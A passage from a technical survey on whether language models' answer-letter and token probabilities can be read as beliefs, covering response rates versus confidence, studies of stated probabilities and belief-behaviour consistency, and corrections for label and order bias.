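If only one extra measurement is possible, a modest sample of free replies is usually the best choice, because it shows how often the model declines, which a forced method can't measure. A forced result could then be reported like this: "The model declined in 140 of 200 free replies. After an answer prefix, B had 60% of the total probability on the option letters."

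## When the letters' shares can be called a belief

A reader who sees that B has 60% of the probability on the option letters could take the figure in at least three ways:

- *Response rate*: of the replies that begin with an option letter, 60% begin with B.
- *Confidence*: there is a 60% chance that B is the right answer.
- *Event probability*: there is a 60% chance that the event described in B happens.

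Renormalised letter probabilities are response rates by construction if the software samples at a temperature of 1. People usually use "belief" to mean confidence or the probability of an event, and interpreting the letter probabilities in either of those ways requires a further argument.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Suppose someone tells a model that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, tosses it out of sight and asks which side came up. If the model answers "heads" with probability $r$, its expected accuracy is

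$$0.6\,r + 0.4\,(1-r) = 0.4 + 0.2\,r$$

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that answers "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" otherwise will be right 52% of the time. Always answering "heads" would raise that to 60%, the best possible rate. A model trained to be right as often as possible should therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads", even if it knows the coin's odds exactly.

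A small change to the question also separates confidence from event probability:

| Question | Best response rate for "heads" | Confidence that "heads" is right | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side came up? | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Which side is more likely to come up? | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A response rate of 60% would make sense for a base model continuing an honest record of many tosses, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. Later training with rewards favours the highest-scoring reply. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original distribution $P_0$. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a weight $\beta$, and $R(y)$ is the average reward for answer $y$, the best distribution is

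$$P(y) \propto P_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Let $P_0$ be 60% heads, and let a correct answer earn a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.6 for "heads" and 0.4 for "tails". The trained model answers "heads" 80% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$ and 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. The coin is the same in both cases, so neither percentage measures its chance of landing heads.

### The case against token probabilities as event probabilities

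In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to make the same distinction. They argue that an answer's probability matches the event's probability only if the model estimates the event's probability correctly and gives its answers in proportion to that estimate. Training for accuracy works against the second condition.

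Going back to a base model doesn't solve the problem, because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

*Express Your Doubts* proposes asking the model to state a probability instead. "60%" is then the most accurate reply to a question about the coin, so answering well no longer conflicts with reporting the estimate. According to the paper, stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but better models can overcome this weakness. The conference abstract calls this approach "the only theoretically sound method", and the May 2026 version calls it "a theoretically sound method". The second wording is easier to defend, since the paper also allows for a separately trained probability estimator.

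The argument could also explain why instruction-tuned models are often overconfident, giving their chosen answer more probability than its chance of being right. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat this as a calibration failure, since a good answerer should concentrate probability on its best guess. Overconfidence fits their account, but it would also appear if a model's estimates of its own accuracy were too high. And a perfect answerer would put almost 100% on its best guess for every question, whether the evidence was strong or weak. Real models' letter probabilities vary more than that, and the variation may carry information.

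Survey researchers sometimes want a different quantity, the share of people who would choose B. Wagner and Abend discuss a model whose replies follow a 2022 survey of American adults, with 80% saying the Earth is round, 10% saying it is flat and the rest unsure. One user in ten would then get a confident falsehood. They would prefer a single reply that describes the disagreement and the scientific evidence. Researchers simulating a survey do want the population figures, but a model can state those too. In most of the surveys that Ahnert and colleagues used, stated distributions came closest to group answers.

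### Coins, dice and a hospital worker

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, measured how far token probabilities can be from the probabilities of events. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin", with an instruction to respond only with the result. They then repeated the prompts with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Each model replied five times to each version. These are GPT-4.1's average probabilities for the answers it gave:

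| Task | Probability if all outcomes are equally likely | Plain prompt | With "fair" or "uniformly at random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 |

Every coin flip came up heads and every die showed a 4. In separate chats, both models could describe the correct distributions. GPT-4.1's near-certain "heads" is therefore poor evidence that it believes coins are unfair. "Heads" is a valid reply to "Flip a coin" each time, and a single request gives no reason to vary the answer.

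DeepSeek-Chat's figures need more caution. It answered 4 in all ten die rolls, although its reported average probabilities for 4 were only 0.3 and 0.593. If the software had sampled with those probabilities, it would have produced ten 4s in about 2 of every 10,000 sets of ten rolls. Either the software must have sampled differently or the reported probabilities were not the ones it used.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared two ways a model can use the same information. In the first, which they call explicit reasoning, the model answers a multiple-choice question about a probability. In the second, implicit reasoning, it continues a text about a possible outcome, and the researchers examine the next-token probabilities.

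In one example, Llama-3.3-70B received statistics about hospital workers, 18% of whom worked in surgical wards. Anxiety affected 13% of the surgical staff and 10% of the others. The question was how likely it was that Sam, a hospital worker, had anxiety. The right answer is

$$0.18 \times 13\% + 0.82 \times 10\% \approx 11\%$$

The model gave the letter for "11%" a probability of 99.96%. Sam's chance of having anxiety is the 11% in the option's text, so the 99.96% is at most the model's confidence in the calculation.

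In an ordinary conversation with the same statistics, the model argued that anxiety was the most common condition, then calculated 10.54% for anxiety and 14.56% for burnout. Wagner and Abend's argument doesn't excuse this mistake, because a model that aims for accuracy should have picked burnout. Mondal and colleagues want token probabilities to match the true ones, or at least to favour the most likely outcome. The weaker requirement is the fairer test of a model trained to answer questions, and the model failed it here even though it had chosen the right letter.

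### What direct measurement can reveal

The best-known argument for reading probabilities directly comes from linguistics. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested models' linguistic knowledge in two ways. The first was to read the probability of a word or sentence directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The second was to ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

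Hu and Levy used three kinds of question or instruction for the second method. The answers were generally worse than the direct measurements, and agreed with them less as the prompt moved further from the original task. A wrong answer to a question about language therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

Wagner and Abend object that the two methods shouldn't give the same probabilities. The probability of "are" in running text should roughly match its frequency, but it should be close to 1 when the model is asked for the most likely word. Their objection explains why the distributions differ, but not why the prompted judgements were worse, since asking for the most likely word should still produce the right one.

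Hu and Levy's finding supports first-token scoring less than it may seem to. First-token scoring takes an answer letter's probability directly from the model, but the letter follows a question, so the method has much in common with their prompted judgements. Their direct method is closer to scoring the whole text of an option as a natural continuation. Their warning about negative results does apply to first-token scoring. If a model declines or gives the wrong letter, the information may still show up in another measurement.

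Medical exam questions provide more direct evidence about letters. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States licensing exam. Each reply had to state an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers recorded the letter's probability where the model wrote it, after "The correct answer is:", without renormalising. They compared this probability with the stated confidence by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

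| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, letter probability | Threshold for letter probability | Right above threshold | Right below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 78% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% | 78% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 98% | 66% |

The thresholds, rounded here, are those that best separated right answers from wrong ones on these questions. Letter probabilities separated them better than stated confidence did for all nine models, mainly because the models stated high confidence almost regardless of whether they were right. Even the smaller models' letter probabilities therefore contain some information about correctness, as the probability of "True" against "False" did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

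The probabilities are still too high to take literally. Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when the letter it chose had a probability above 91%. A researcher could use the probabilities to decide which answers to check first, but would need to recalibrate them on questions with known answers before treating 91% as a degree of confidence.

### Inferring a belief from many replies

A belief should affect more than one reply. If a model takes a patient to be at high risk of kidney disease, it should give a high probability when asked for one, recommend a test, and accept a bet on the diagnosis at suitable odds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' replies are connected in this way.

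They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from clinical data whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

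The statistical model behind the analysis assigns each case a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ in reply to prompt $j$,

$$\ln\frac{P(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{P(a_j = 0 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The constant $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily the prompt produces a "yes" in general, and $\beta_j$ reflects how sharply the reply depends on $z$. Stated probabilities vary randomly around $z$. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from some of the replies and used it to predict the others, which would fail if the replies had nothing in common.

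It worked well for the most capable models. The concordance index, which extends AUC to replies with more than two possible values, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower. Giving the statistical model two hidden numbers per case brought no detectable improvement.

Smolin and Wilder then checked how much a researcher loses by asking for one probability instead of using all the other replies. With $c$ for the concordance index, they calculated

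$$\frac{c_{\text{one stated probability}} - 0.5}{c_{\text{all other replies}} - 0.5}$$

For the best models the ratio was above 90%. For example, if all the other replies gave 0.90, a single stated probability would have to give at least 0.86. For weak models the ratio was much lower, and even the full set of replies predicted their behaviour less well. The ratio compares two ways of predicting, so 90% doesn't mean that the stated probability predicts 90% of decisions.

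#### The same decision in three forms

Some prompts presented the same decision in different forms. Suppose missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of a case, acting is worthwhile when $2p > 1 - p$, which means when $p$ is above one third. An instruction to act above 33% and a bet at two-to-one odds should both have the same effect.

GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B shifted with the form of the prompt, and models often needed a higher $z$ to act when the action was a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model can still have something like degrees of belief, but its stated percentages and its decisions may be on different scales. Someone studying a small model should therefore question it in several ways.

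The hidden number can also change while a model reasons. When Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 stated probabilities for the same case repeatedly, roughly half of the variation came from differences between the samples of reasoning they had written before answering.

#### What the method leaves open

Even when a model's belief predicts its behaviour, the belief can be false or the model's report of it incomplete. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for incomplete reports in medical diagnosis by asking models for a probability and, in a separate chat, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, also knowing the decision would not help predict whether the patient has the disease. The decisions did help, but very little for the strongest models.

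Neither study tested the probabilities of answer letters. A researcher could add them to Smolin and Wilder's analysis as one more measurement and see how well these probabilities predict the other replies. Their questions concern claims that are true or false, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Label and order bias

A letter's share can also reflect the letter itself. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separates two causes: token bias, a preference for a label such as "A" whatever option it stands for, and position bias, a preference for a place in the list. Token bias was the main cause in the models tested, while position bias was less regular and depended on the model and the task. The paper also introduced PriDe, the correction for letter preferences that Wang, Hu and colleagues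 compared with text answers.

Mondal and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that show how much these biases can matter. In one, reordering the options changed benchmark scores by ten percentage points or more. In the other, changing the numbering scheme had a similar effect.

The usual control is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average the results. Suppose a model would give "Support" 60% and "Oppose" 40% without label bias, but the label A multiplies an option's odds by four.

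| Reading | Share for "Support" |
|---|---|
| "Support" has label A | 86% |
| "Support" has label B | 27% |
| Average of the two percentages | 56% |
| Average of the log odds, converted back | 60% |

Averaging the percentages removes most of the bias, and averaging the log odds removes all of it. With $n$ options, the researcher can rotate the list $n$ times so that each option has each label once. Writing $q_k(o)$ for option $o$'s share in order $k$, the corrected share is

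$$\bar q(o) = \frac{\exp\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \ln q_k(o)\big)}{\sum_{o'} \exp\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \ln q_k(o')\big)}$$

The correction is exact only if a label or position multiplies an option's odds by the same factor in every order. Rotation also changes an option's label and position together, so it can't show which of them caused the bias. To find out, the researcher can keep the options in place and swap only the letters, listing "B. Support" above "A. Oppose".

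### When the model rarely answers

Averaging over orders matters more when a model mostly declines to answer. Suppose the letters hold 2% of the probability, and B gets 60% of that in every order, whichever option is labeled B. The corrected shares come out even because the letters' probabilities contain no information about the options, so they aren't evidence that the model is evenly divided between them. If one option instead gets the 60% whichever letter it is given, its share at least depends on its content.

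Even then, the 60% may not correspond to any degree of belief. Wagner and Abend treat a model's output as a mixture of different ways of responding, such as making a best guess or reporting an observed result. They list an invalid response as a possible outcome of the coin question but don't work out what happens when it is common. Extending their mixture to declining gives

$$q(B) = \frac{\sum_{f} P(f \mid x)\,P(B \mid f)}{\sum_{f} P(f \mid x)}$$

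where $f$ runs over the ways of responding that produce an option letter. Declining drops out of the formula, so when it is common, B's share depends entirely on ways of responding that are rare.

When a model rarely answers, a letter's share of the answers can change a great deal for reasons that have little to do with the question. Suppose a model declines 98% of the time, gives B as its best guess 1.2% of the time, and copies the letter A from an example in the prompt 0.8% of the time. B's share is 60%, although the best guess is always B. If a new wording raises copying to 2.8%, the model still declines 96% of the time, but B's share falls to 30%. In a model that never declines, the same increase in copying would lower B's share only from 99.2% to 97.2%.

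The ratio may still be informative, as it was in the True/False experiment. But without known answers to check it against, the share only describes how the few replies that begin with a letter would divide. It can't show how often the model would choose B if it stopped declining, because anything that stops it from declining, such as a new instruction or an answer prefix, also changes the text that the probabilities depend on.

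Removing the refusals would not turn the share into an event probability either. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a model might decline in 90% of its replies, answer "heads" in 9.9% and "tails" in 0.1%. Of the replies that name a side, the share for heads would be 99%. Asking the model to state a probability is better in principle, but a small model may decline that request too, as Llama-3.1-8B's replies to Chen and colleagues suggest.

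Many opinion questions, such as "Should the government spend more on defence?", have no agreed right answer and aren't about an event, so confidence and event probability don't have their usual meanings. A researcher could still test whether the model consistently favours one side, perhaps by adapting Smolin and Wilder's method with a degree of support in place of $z$. The researcher could prompt the model to rate a policy, choose between two budgets and advise an undecided voter. If the letters' shares predicted the model's answers, that would be some reason to call the shares a measure of its opinion. If the model also declined most of these prompts, there would be too few answers to test the claim.
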